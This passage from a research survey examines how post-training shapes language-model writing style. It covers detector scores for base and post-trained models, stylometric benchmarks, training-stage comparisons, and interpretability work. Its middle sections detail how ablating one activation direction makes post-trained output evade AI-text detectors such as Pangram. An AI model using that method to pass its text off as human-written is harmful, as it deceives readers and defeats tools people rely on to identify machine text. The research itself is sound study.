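| Opinion pieces | 6.11 | 5.11 | 4.78 |

In all five rows, the score drops more from human to base than from base to post-trained. This may not mean that most of the difference exists before post-training, because the human scores are probably inflated. The collection includes some of the sources of the human passages, so a passage can match a copy of itself. The comparison between the base and post-trained models is fairer, although a base model could still score higher by reciting an article it had memorised.

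The lower score after post-training counts slightly against the idea that models fall back on the web's stock phrases, since more stock phrases should mean more matches. It isn't decisive, because long matches contribute most to the average and most tics are only a few words long.

Anand and colleagues then ran seven detectors on the continuations. Pangram, a commercial detector and the most accurate of the seven in their tests, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained continuations as machine-written and 9.2% of the base ones. GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Six of the seven detectors flagged the post-trained text more often than the base text, and the one exception also had a high false positive rate.

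Anand and colleagues filtered degenerate text, such as endless repetition, out of the base continuations and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rank the candidates. This avoids comparing polished prose with gibberish, but the 9.2% therefore describes the better base outputs rather than typical ones. The screening may also have removed some of the repetition that the word-by-word view predicts.

The prompts differed too. Base models received the raw opening, sometimes with a label such as "The following is a short story", while post-trained models received a chat request to write a piece beginning with the same words. As a check, Anand and colleagues gave the same raw text to both models in each of three pairs. The detection rate was still higher for the post-trained model, by 50.7 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 30.8 for Qwen2.5 7B and 89.9 for Gemma 2 9B. So the prompt format matters, perhaps a great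 deal for Qwen, but doesn't explain the whole gap. The check is imperfect because post-trained models wrote noticeably worse when continuing raw text.

### Why base text looks human to detectors

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, found much the same with shorter openings. They gave models the first sentence of each of 256 human-written passages and scored only what the models added. For the base version of Llama 3 8B, the average probability of a human author was 96.7% according to GPTZero and 98.8% according to Pangram. For the post-trained version, the averages were 30.3% and 17.1%. These averages aren't directly comparable with Anand and colleagues' figures, which are shares of texts. The gap was similar for Qwen3 8B, and it remained when the opening sentence was machine-written.

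The researchers also trained the post-trained models further on ordinary educational web pages, using plain next-token prediction. The continuations regained much of their human score from the detectors. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of finished models, because the researchers changed the training and the scores changed with it. It shows that training on more web text can undo much of the effect, but it doesn't identify which part of post-training caused it.

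Both studies support the view that post-training is the main source of what these detectors pick up. A base model, which has learned only to predict text and writes one token at a time, mostly passes as human, while its post-trained counterpart mostly doesn't. The simplest forms of the other two views don't easily explain this difference, but more qualified forms remain plausible. Post-training may amplify a habit that was rare in the base model, or sharpen the probabilities until a safe phrase becomes the usual choice.

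But both studies rely on the same two commercial detectors, and a low detector score doesn't prove that a text has no signature. If a detector's training examples of AI text came mostly from assistants, it may never have learned how base-model text differs from human writing. Xu and colleagues ask whether current detectors can reliably identify base-model text. Answering that question requires a measure of style that doesn't depend on a detector.

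### Style measured directly

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) provide one such measure in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*. They gave models the first 500 words of human texts from many genres and compared the continuations with the human text that followed. For English, they used six dimensions that the linguist Douglas Biber derived in 1988 from 67 features of grammar and vocabulary. For example, one dimension separates narrative from other writing and depends partly on past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns.

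Authors also change style within a text, so the benchmark allows for that. On each dimension d, the score is

b_d = (average difference between human and model continuations) / (standard error of the difference between the two human parts)

and the overall score combines the dimensions as a distance, B = √(Σ b_d²). Lower is better.

The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human texts in English, with an overall shift comparable to the difference between the two human parts. An older OpenAI base model, davinci-002, also did well, particularly on a dimension where most models used more explicit references than the human writers did. According to Milička and colleagues, its training text contained no output from earlier language models. Llama 3.1 may have been trained on some such output and still scored best, so any machine text in its pre-training data did not prevent it from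 following a human style.

In one example, the human opening is a memoir about the word "hope". Llama's continuation is plain and close to the original. GPT-4.5's is full of adjectives and uses negative parallelism to describe hope: "It's not apologetic; instead, it is brave, grounding, life-giving". However, the human author was also drawing contrasts in the same passage.

The comparison between base and post-trained models works only in English. In Czech, neither version of Llama 3.1 produced usable text, and nor did davinci-002. The models that could write Czech were much further from human style than they were in English. Even Claude 3 Opus, the closest to human style, scored about 40, which hardly any model exceeded in English. The cause could be post-training or the small share of Czech in the pre-training text, and there is no way to separate the two without a working base model.

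Milička and colleagues also varied the temperature between 0 and 1 and found no systematic effect on style. If word-by-word choice produced the style, lower temperatures should make it stronger. But Biber's dimensions are broad, and a model could double its use of "not just" without moving far on any of them. Changing the instructions did have a large effect. When GPT-3.5 Turbo received ChatGPT's long standard prompt instead of a short one, its style became closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own style under the short prompt, with no retraining. Comparisons that give base and post-trained models different prompts therefore call for caution.

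Base models do have a signature of their own, at least in fiction. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, cut 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker* at various points and had four versions of the open model OLMo 32B continue them, one from each stage of training. They converted the continuations into numerical summaries designed to capture style and not content, then measured how far each version's output lay from the human stories and how much its style varied from story to story:

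| Version | Squared distance from human style | Variation between stories (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.25 | 6.03 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| After preference learning | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The base model is closest to human style partly because its output varies so much that, taken together, it overlaps the human stories. But it wrote about conflict far more often than people did. About 47% of its sentences expressed conflict, compared with 20% of the human ones. After all the training stages the share was 7.5%, so post-training moved it from well above the human level to well below it. Readers who call machine fiction flat are describing the later model, and readers who had seen only base models would probably call it melodramatic instead.

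### Example answers or rewards

Post-training has several steps, but most comparisons so far treat it as one. Anand and colleagues, who also found a direction inside some models linked to the difference in detection, say they can't trace that difference to a particular ingredient by comparing outputs. In Li and colleagues' table, the distance increases most during supervised fine-tuning, before any reward is used. But the prompt also changes at that stage, from a raw story to a chat request, so the increase reflects both changes. The distance grows again with preference learning, when the format stays the same.

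*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 25 measures of content and form to track two open model families, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through post-training. The conventions that distinguish one model from another emerged during supervised fine-tuning, and preference learning then strengthened some and weakened others. This fits the earlier finding that "serendipity" became OLMo's favourite word after fine-tuning and then became less common. The results suggest that the example answers used in fine-tuning can give a model its distinctive style before preference learning begins.

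Peng and colleagues come closest to tracing how one tic develops during training. They counted the Mandarin form of negative parallelism in 12 checkpoints from five open model families, and it became more common at all seven transitions between checkpoints that they could observe. In OLMo 2, the rate rose by 0.077 per 10,000 characters with fine-tuning and by a further 0.124 with preference learning. In Tülu 3, the increases were 0.019 and 0.154. If these figures are taken at face value, both kinds of training contribute, and preference learning contributes more.

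These changes are very small, however. An increase of 0.154 means one more instance in about 65,000 characters, and most of these models used the pattern less often than people do. Leaving out answers that hit the length limit also reverses the rise in OLMo 2 during fine-tuning. Commercial models may therefore have come to overuse the pattern through a different process from the one recorded in this study.

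The preference data doesn't explain the rise either. In Tülu 3's data, 86 of 271,958 winning answers contained the pattern, compared with 75 of the losing ones. OLMo 2's data had a somewhat larger gap. Once Peng and colleagues allowed for answer length and the proportion of Chinese characters, neither dataset showed a clear preference for the pattern.

A separate test gives the reward explanation more support. Peng and colleagues changed "not X, but Y" to "Y, not X" in a set of answers and had five public reward models score both versions. Among pairs with equal ratings for general quality, three of the models scored the original higher in 73% to 78% of the cases where the scores differed. One more often scored the reversed version higher, and each result rests on only about 50 pairs. Still, a reward model can evidently give this phrasing a higher score even when the answer is no better in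 any other respect that the ratings captured. It is unknown whether the reward signals used to train commercial models did the same.

### Elias in the lighthouse

Counting words in the training data gives another clue. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models for 20,000 stories with prompts no more specific than "Write a story". Over half the stories included a lighthouse, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara" and "Elara". They then looked for these words in the public training data of OLMo 3, a later model in the same family and one of the four they tested.

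The name "Elara" appeared about once per million words in OLMo 3's pre-training fiction, 108 times per million in its post-training fiction, and 1,221 times per million in the stories the four models wrote. Copying the web can't explain the increase, and copying the post-training stories would account for less than a tenth of the final rate, so something else must have amplified the habit.

The share of post-training stories with any of the 11 words rises from stage to stage:

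| Stage | Stories | Stories with one of the words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| Preference learning | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

Hamilton and Mimno emphasise the preference data, but in absolute numbers the model was trained on nearly four times as many of these stories during fine-tuning as during preference learning. They did not remove any of the stories and retrain the model, or count the words in its output after each stage, so it is unclear which stage is responsible. They suggest that training to avoid adult content and copyrighted characters may favour harmless figures such as a lighthouse keeper, which is plausible but has not been tested.

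### Where the variety goes

Several studies have measured a related change, the loss of variety in a model's answers. This matters for the word-by-word view, which depends on something sharpening the model's probabilities. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tracked the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, as two sizes of OLMo 2 wrote stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning reduced it by 42.3% and preference learning by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the reductions were 14.9% and 25.6%. Sharpening therefore happened at both stages, and the stage with the larger effect differed between the two models.

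Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, came closer to an experiment. They compared three lines of OLMo 3 models that all go back to the same base model. The Think line learned from reasoning examples by two other models, and the Instruct line from a broader mixture. A third line skipped both example answers and preference learning and went straight to reinforcement learning. For each model they sampled 16 answers per prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The changes here are percentages of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks:

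| Line | Fine-tuning | Preference learning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct reach nearly the same result by different routes, so a study of only one could have led readers to blame the wrong training stage in the other. The Instruct line began from the fine-tuned Think model, and its broader examples restored some of the variety that Think's narrower ones had removed. The last row shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to make answers uniform. The rewards here were mostly for tasks such as mathematics, code and following instructions, so this result is weaker evidence about what happens when graders score prose.

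Measuring variety of meaning is also a poor substitute for counting tics. On story prompts, the Think line's stories became much more alike in meaning while their wording became more varied. Conversely, a model could tell many different stories and still mention a goblin in each.

### Changing one stage at a time

Separating the effects of examples and rewards would require an openly documented model, a count of specific tics at every checkpoint, and retraining with one stage changed at a time. Nobody seems to have published a study that does all of this. Peng and colleagues counted a tic at each stage but didn't retrain anything. Karouzos and colleagues compared different training data, but they measured variety rather than specific tics.

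Peng and colleagues outline part of the missing experiment. The experiment would start every preference-learning run from the same fine-tuned model, keep the prompts and the amount of training fixed, and add "not X, but Y" to the preference pairs or remove it from them. Repeating each run with different random seeds would show how much the result varies by chance.

A fuller version would also edit the example answers, producing four models that cover every combination of examples with or without the pattern and preferred answers with or without it. If the pattern grows only when the preferred answers contain it, rewards are the better explanation. If it appears after fine-tuning and the preference pairs make no difference, the examples are the better explanation. If all four models overuse it, the cause is more likely to be the base model or a broader preference that the edits didn't touch,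 such as a liking for emphatic prose. Sampling every checkpoint at two temperatures with the same prompt format would also test the word-by-word view.

The experiment would have to cover several tics, because training may affect each one differently. Freeburg's small Llama model used a few em dashes before post-training and none afterwards, while "nuanced" became more common after post-training in another small Llama.

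## Whether the style can be found inside the model

Post-training adjusts parameters throughout a network, but the resulting change in style could still depend on one or a few directions in the network's activations. In some models, for example, refusal seems to depend largely on a single direction. If style worked the same way, removing one direction would make an assistant sound much less like an assistant. If style consisted of many separately computed habits, removing one direction would change little, or would remove some habits and leave others.

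Researchers can look for the style by recording a model's activations while it writes or while it reads someone else's text. The two overlap, because a model also processes its own earlier words before choosing the next one. But evidence from reading only shows what a model can distinguish. A model could have a feature that responds to long-winded introductions in other people's text and never write one itself. Explaining why a model writes as it does requires evidence from writing, ideally with an intervention that changes the output.

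### A direction that separates assistants from base models

The best evidence for a location comes from writing. Anand and colleagues, whose comparison of continuations appeared in the previous section, took 25 openings, five from each of their kinds of writing, and had a base model and its post-trained counterpart continue them. At each layer they averaged the residual stream over all the tokens that each model had generated. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction:

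v = (μ_post − μ_base) / ‖μ_post − μ_base‖

To ablate this direction, they subtracted from each activation vector x the part that lies along v:

x′ = x − α(x · v)v

With α = 1, the subtraction removes the vector's whole extent along v. Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 5) for the post-trained model and (2, 1) for the base model. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). If the post-trained model's vector at some word is (4, 6), its extent along v is 4 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 7.2. Subtracting 7.2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (−0.32, 0.24), whose extent along v is zero.

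Ablation doesn't restore the base model. In the example, the average extent along v is 7 for the post-trained model and 2 for the base model, so ablation, which sets the extent to 0, overshoots the base model's average. A real base model's average could have any value.

Each layer yields a candidate for v. Anand and colleagues tried each candidate on the 25 openings, scored the results with the Pangram detector, and kept the one whose text was detected least often. They then removed that direction at every layer while the model continued 500 new openings. The ablation therefore tests a direction in activation space and doesn't tie the style to a particular layer.

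These are the results for eight of the eleven models, with the changes in percentage points:

| Model | Flagged by Pangram before ablation | Change, Pangram | Change, ImBD | Change, Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100.0% | −98.0 | −45.6 | −20.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 98.2% | −95.6 | −47.3 | −58.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.6% | −87.2 | −14.4 | −26.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.8% | −73.2 | −24.4 | −26.4 |
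| Mistral 7B | 99.0% | −36.4 | −7.0 | −42.9 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99.2% | −9.8 | −29.4 | −3.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 99.0% | −6.0 | −0.4 | +8.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 95.6% | −5.8 | −2.4 | +12.2 |

Pangram's detection rate fell by 73 to 98 points in seven of the eleven models. (The paper's text says eight, but its table lists seven.) The rates for ImBD and Binoculars, two open-source detectors not used to choose the direction, mostly fell too, though usually by much less. Changing the activations changed the output, which is causal evidence that something along the direction contributes to what Pangram detects in those seven models.

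As a control, Anand and colleagues removed random directions from four of the models. The best of five random directions lowered Pangram's rate by at most 1.6 points, while the chosen direction lowered it by 70 to 99 points on the same prompts. This shows that not every ablation fools the detector, but the control is fairly easy to pass. Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction carries on average 1/4,096 of a vector's squared length, and removing it barely disturbs the model. A harder control would remove a direction that carries as much of the activation as v does but concerns something else, such as the difference between news and fiction.

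### What the direction contains

The direction v may represent more than style. Each model wrote its own continuations, so the two averages differ partly because the texts differ. Only the post-trained model received a chat request, so part of v could reflect the presence of a conversation. Giving both models the same text in the same format would help separate these possibilities.

A fall in detection would also mean little if the ablation had ruined the prose. Anand and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare 50 sets of continuations from five models, scoring each text from 1 to 5. The ablated text scored 0.76 points lower than the ordinary post-trained text for fluency and 0.74 lower for relevance to the prompt. It scored higher than the base model's text, by 0.81 points for fluency and 2.22 for relevance. The ablation hardly affected one of the five models, OLMo 3 7B, so the average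 may understate the loss of quality in the others. One author also rated 60 pairs without knowing which text was which, and found a gap of 0.50 points for fluency and none for relevance.

In individual passages, the ablation changes the style but also does some damage. In a story by Qwen2.5 7B, a storm came "rolling in like an endless ocean of dark clouds". The ablated version has "The rain came down so hard as we walked through it", which is plainer and which many readers would prefer. But in an essay by Llama 3.1 8B on Chinese culture, the ablation produced "the way we get these things, that's change". Removing the direction evidently removes some fluency along with the polish. A detector could well classify either ablated passage as human writing, the second because its grammar is poor.

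Anand and colleagues also varied the strength of the ablation. Detection had already dropped sharply at α = 0.25, while quality kept getting worse at higher strengths. They take the early drop as a sign that the effect doesn't depend on carefully tuning α. The drop is less surprising given that the subtraction is repeated at every layer. After ten layers at α = 0.25, about 6% (0.75¹⁰) of the original component along the direction remains, not counting what the layers themselves add.

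### How the detector's choice affects the result

Pangram both chose the direction and supplied the headline result. Testing on new openings guards against a direction that happened to suit the first 25, but it doesn't show that Pangram's idea of machine style is the right one. Anand and colleagues repeated the search with other detectors. All the candidates were still differences between the same two models, taken at different layers:

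| Model | Detector that chose the direction | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pangram | 29.6% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Binoculars | 79.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Pangram | 1.6% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Binoculars | 64.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Pangram | 13.6% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Binoculars | 98.4% | 41.6% |

The study's clearest evidence against a single location for machine style is that removing the direction selected using Binoculars for Qwen left Pangram's detection rate at 98.4%. If machine style lay along one direction, using either detector should have led to much the same direction, and removing it should have evaded both. The detectors appear to respond to at least partly separate properties of the text that depend on different directions.

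Different kinds of writing, such as fiction and scientific abstracts, also seem to share a good part of whatever post-training adds, though not all of it. Anand and colleagues calculated a separate direction for each kind of writing, and the cosine similarity between any two ranged from about 0.4 to about 0.87, where 1 means identical. Unrelated directions in a space this large would have a similarity close to 0. Directions fitted to one kind of writing were also no more reliable at reducing detection than the general one.

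### Where the ablation fails

Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 3 7B are the main exceptions, with falls of only about 6 points. Tülu started from the same base model as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for which the fall was 73 points. The two models therefore share an architecture and pre-training text, so the gap must come from how their developers carried out post-training.

Anand and colleagues also ran the ablation after each stage of both models' post-training. Averaging their figures over the five kinds of writing gives these changes in Pangram's rate, in percentage points:

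| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | −43 | −3 | −6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | +5 | −5 | −6 |

In Tülu, removing one direction worked fairly well after fine-tuning but barely worked after preference learning. Anand and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning generally introduces the part of the style that their method can remove. In OLMo, however, the ablation slightly raised the detection rate after fine-tuning, which doesn't fit that conclusion.

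The directions seem to have changed less than their effect did. Anand and colleagues compared directions across models by how similar in meaning the words they promote are. The directions in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the three Tülu checkpoints had similarities of 0.91 to 0.98. Yet removing them had a large effect on Llama and the first Tülu checkpoint, and hardly any on the later two. Qwen2.5 1.5B had a direction unlike most of the others, but removing it still lowered detection by 90 points.

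One possible explanation is that Tülu produces the same style through several routes after preference learning. Something similar may happen in Llama and Qwen2.5 7B, where the method does work. When the researchers removed each layer's own direction at that layer only, Pangram still flagged 85.5% of Llama's texts and 92.8% of Qwen2.5 7B's, compared with 29.6% and 13.6% when they removed the single chosen direction everywhere. Later layers may restore what an earlier layer has lost. Removing several directions from Tülu at once would test this explanation.

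### Features in a model that writes novels

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for individual writing habits instead of one overall difference. Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, applied one to a novel-writing model built by their company, Pageshift Entertainment. To make it, they trained a 14-billion-parameter base model on about 6,000 public-domain books, hoping to avoid the explanatory manner of assistants. Their autoencoder has 82,944 features, of which at most 64 are active at any token.

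They found candidate features in four steps:

1. A language model read 3,600 generated samples and proposed labels for recurring patterns, which came down to 1,632 after merging.
2. It marked the words in the samples that expressed each label, and the researchers looked for features that were active on or near those words.
3. It renamed the features according to the passages where they were most active.
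4. The researchers tested whether each feature influenced the next word.

For the last step, they took a passage and two possible next words, such as "conflict" and "peace", and measured how far the gap between the two raw scores shrank when they removed the feature. They call this the support score. A score of s means that the feature multiplies the odds of the expected word by exp(s) at temperature 1. They kept five individual features or mechanisms and one broader family:

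| Feature | Tests | Average support score | Effect on the odds | Tests with the expected sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conflict | 24 | 0.847 | × 2.33 | 79% |
| Immediate threat | 24 | 0.527 | × 1.69 | 83% |
| Search for a hidden truth | 32 | 0.142 | × 1.15 | 62% |
| Survival at a cost | 64 | 0.138 | × 1.15 | 61% |
| Secret or uncanny discovery | 32 | 0.018 | × 1.02 | 44% |
| Explanatory paragraphs about plot and premise | 216 | 0.016 | × 1.02 | 53% |

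The conflict feature has a clear effect. For "conflict" against "peace" alone, its average score was 1.42, which multiplies the odds of "conflict" by about four. But the features with clear effects concern subject matter, and a preference for danger over comfort has more to do with plot than style. The features in the last row come closest to what readers mean by style, since they are active when the prose explains how a conflict or a character develops, but their average effect is close to zero.

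That result could mean that a manner of writing is spread over too many features for any one of them to matter much. The test could also have missed their effect, since a feature that makes paragraphs more explanatory might lengthen the sentences or add a closing moral without making "truth" more likely than "routine" as the next word. Zierstek and colleagues treat the family as a general mode of writing and don't claim that it represents a single concept. Their model was also trained to avoid sounding like an assistant, so its features may differ from those behind an assistant's tics.

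### What a model registers while reading

Other work with autoencoders examines how a model responds to text it didn't write. In *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) fed human and machine-written texts to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The machine texts came from many models, from early open ones to GPT-4o. For each text, they summed each feature's activations over all the tokens, then tested how well the totals separated human from machine writing. Features from layer 16 generalised best to new collections of text.

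Some features worked for many subjects and many models, and others only in particular places. The descriptions below come from people who read the texts with the highest activations, and from GPT-4o, which described how Gemma's output changed when the researchers artificially strengthened a feature:

| Feature | Description | Where it separates the texts |
|---|---|---|
| 3608 | Excessive complexity | Most subjects and recent models |
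| 4645 | Assertive claims | Most subjects and recent models |
| 8264 | Repetition of the same ideas | Nearly perfect for GPT-3.5 and later GPT models |
| 12390 | Overcomplicated syntax | Scientific papers |
| 6513 | Excessive detail | Finance |
| 4773 | Invented facts | Wikipedia articles |

The general features seem to track the style of more recent models. They did worse than chance on text from older models such as Flan and T0, so they don't identify machine text in general. They were also less useful on student essays and restaurant reviews, where the prompts had encouraged a more personal style.

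The descriptions of these features are uncertain. A public catalogue describes feature 3608 as responding to mathematical expressions and 4645 as responding to words about diabetes. Kuznetsov and colleagues consider those labels too narrow, but the disagreement shows how much a label depends on which texts someone examines. Gemma-2-2B is also too small to contain the facts needed to check most statements in an encyclopedia, so feature 4773 presumably responds to something that tends to accompany invented facts. Because each total is a sum over the whole text, longer texts get higher totals. The researchers did check for superficial properties such as sentence length, and found that the features most sensitive to them overlapped little with those their classifier relied on.

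This list of features is weak evidence that the model itself represents style in many separate ways, because a sparse autoencoder can split one broad property into several narrow features.

Differences in subject matter also complicate the search for a machine style. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) also separated human from machine text using features of an unmodified Gemma-2-2B, but the most useful ones included signs of HTML code and software licences. Those features reflect which documents were in the collection more than how machines write.

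### From reading to writing

Neither of these reading studies shows that Gemma uses the features when it writes in its own style. Kuznetsov and colleagues did strengthen features during writing, by adding a multiple of each feature's direction to the residual stream. This shows that strengthening a feature can change the text in a particular way. To show that Gemma's ordinary prose depends on a feature, they would have had to remove it and see whether the corresponding stylistic habit disappeared.

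*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) describes a vector found by contrasting the model's activations on its own texts with those on human texts. The vector is more active when the model reads prose typical of post-trained models. Removing it lowered Llama's claims of authorship from about 50% of texts to under 30%, whoever the real author was. Adding it while the model wrote freely led to more output related to the self. So the vector links recognising assistant prose with claiming to have written it, which is different from producing that prose.

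Changing a model's judgement of a text may not change how the model represents that text. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), a model gave a probability of about 0.85 that it had written its own summaries and 0.16 that it had written human ones. Pushing its activations along a direction linked to uncertainty about the next token moved both figures to about 0.99, and pushing them the other way moved both to about 0.05. Most of this effect came from activations outside the summary. The intervention mainly changed the verdict, so it provides little evidence about how the model represents a summary's style.

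The clearest demonstration that a vector learned from reading can change writing concerns emotional tone. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, had a version of Llama 3 8B read about 54,000 Reddit comments labelled by emotion. For each emotion, they took the average activation on its comments and subtracted the average for the other categories. The result is a style vector v for each layer. While the model answered new prompts, they added it to the activations at a strength λ:

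a′ = a + λv

They then asked 190 people to rate the answers from 0 to 7. As λ rose from 0 to 0.35, the average rating for the target emotion rose from 0.75 to 4.86 for disgust and from 0.85 to 4.80 for fear. Anger, sadness and joy rose less, and surprise didn't rise at all. These ratings are better evidence than a detector's score that readers notice the change, and far more people took part than in Anand and colleagues' check.

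However, using the vectors to steer towards anger also made the answers seem more disgusted and sadder, and for most emotions the text became harder to understand once λ passed about 0.15 to 0.2. Similarly, removing Anand and colleagues' direction reduced fluency somewhat along with the style.

Diallo and colleagues define style broadly, as how something is said, but they tested only emotion. Emotional tone may be easier to steer than a tic such as negative parallelism, because tone can affect every word of an answer, whereas negative parallelism needs particular words in a particular order. Their experiment also adds a tone that the model would not otherwise have used much, so it is good evidence that a direction can produce a style but no evidence about which directions produce an assistant's default style.

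## What interpretability has not explained about style

Removing Anand and colleagues' direction changes the scores of many tokens at every position in a text, and a detector then classifies the resulting text as a whole. This can show that the direction affects an assistant's overall style, but not why the assistant wrote "The garden was not a luxury but a necessity" instead of "The garden was a necessity".

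### Tracing a single phrase

Explaining that choice would normally mean tracing a circuit, the set of components inside a model that together produce a behaviour. Researchers have traced circuits for behaviours such as subject–verb agreement and addition, but nobody seems to have published one for negative parallelism, the em dash or any other familiar stylistic habit. *Artificial Epanorthosis* asserts that no internal module becomes active when a model writes "wait, let me reconsider", but Boggia studied only text.

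The closest work is a search for small groups of neurons that a model uses repeatedly. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million passages and scored how much each neuron influenced the most likely next token. They grouped neurons that were influential together unusually often. They then tested, on new passages, whether removing a group changed the prediction and whether keeping it while removing most other neurons in the same layers preserved the prediction.

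One group of six neurons makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Removing them changed the probability of the model's preferred word by 42 percentage points on average. Removing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, except for four general-purpose ones, changed it by only 8 points.

Another group of six neurons promotes the phrase "each other". After "farmers often come together to help", the model gave "each" a probability of 81%. Without the group, its most likely word was "their". The group promotes "each" only as part of that phrase, so the choice of the first word can depend on a phrase the model hasn't finished. If negative parallelism works similarly, some neurons might promote "not" only when a contrast is coming.

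But "each other" is ordinary English, and Shilov and colleagues did not test whether the model overuses it. Their passages came mainly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, so a habit specific to assistants might not appear in them. The groups of neurons explained at least one layer's contribution to the prediction in only 10.3% of new passages, and at least twelve layers' contributions in 3.3%. The search may have missed some groups, or the other predictions may depend on too many neurons for this method.

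Researchers can also start from the choice between two tokens, as *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) does by tracing the difference between their scores. In one example, a user asks a small Qwen model for a travel itinerary without commas, and the researchers compare a comma with "and" after "In the land of thy golden halls". The same method could compare "not" with "a" after "The garden was". In another case from the study, tracing the difference back to words in the prompt explained little, but tracing it through the model's layers explained more.

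Researchers who think this gap can be closed could reply that tracing has been too laborious to try on many sentences. Software is beginning to automate more of this work. *ADAG* (2026) describes a system that traces a circuit, groups its neurons and describes each group in words without human help, while *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the labelling step. Scale matters because tracing one sentence can explain one use of "not", but explaining why a model uses it too often would require tracing many sentences, including some where the model could have used it and didn't.

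### What happens after "not"

Two studies have traced how models process negation. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on 648 prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models preferred the correct answer to a wrong one on 45% to 58% of the negated prompts, compared with over 90% of the same prompts without negation.

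Zhou and colleagues then looked inside Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Attention first carries information about "not" to the word it negates. Middle layers then build a representation of the whole negated idea, which promotes alternatives such as "mammal". These layers also suppress the original idea, but less strongly. The models still make mistakes because attention in later layers promotes words associated with "amphibian", such as "frog". Disabling some of that attention raised Llama's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%.

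In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) give suppression a larger role. They asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with and without "not". Depending on the model, adding "not" left 37% to 71% of originally correct answers unchanged. When negation worked, components that retrieve "Madrid" became weaker and others promoted a favoured alternative such as "Paris". In Gemma 3 12B, they also found a direction that carries the effect of "not" to the end of the prompt. Subtracting it restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

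These computations could help explain the second half of negative parallelism. After "The garden was not a luxury but", a model has to produce an alternative to "luxury", and it may arrive at "a necessity" in much the same way as it arrives at "mammal" or "Paris". But the prompts in both studies already contained "not", so the studies did not examine the earlier point at which a model either produces a negation or doesn't, which is where a preference for negative parallelism must appear.

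### When a label does not identify a cause

Researchers could look for that preference among the features of a sparse autoencoder, but two features that are active in similar passages can have different effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes, in preliminary results, two features that respond to the word "green" and promote similar words. When a model had to give the colour of grass in one word, inhibiting the first feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the second had no effect. The second feature concerned the numerical colour codes used in web design. Inhibiting it changed the model's answer to a question about the code for green from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is the code for blue.

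The Anthropic researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group affected the model's answer to a given prompt, and they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. They scored the position of the correct feature as

(rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

so 0 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5. With only the passages where each feature was most active, the score was 0.457, barely better than guessing. It improved to 0.355 when Claude also saw which words each feature promoted and which later features it fed into. This suggests that better descriptions can narrow the gap, though ten groups chosen for their similarity can't show how often ordinary labels mislead.

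Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found the same problem in a setting closer to style. They asked three small post-trained models open questions such as "what fascinates you?", and each model kept using a narrow vocabulary. At least one of eight nouns for mental or philosophical categories appeared in 81.7% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers to these questions, but only 0.3% of its answers to practical questions, such as how to change a tyre. In each model, suppressing one feature reduced the habit to between 9% and 40% of its usual rate. This is good evidence that a single feature can help sustain a habit of wording.

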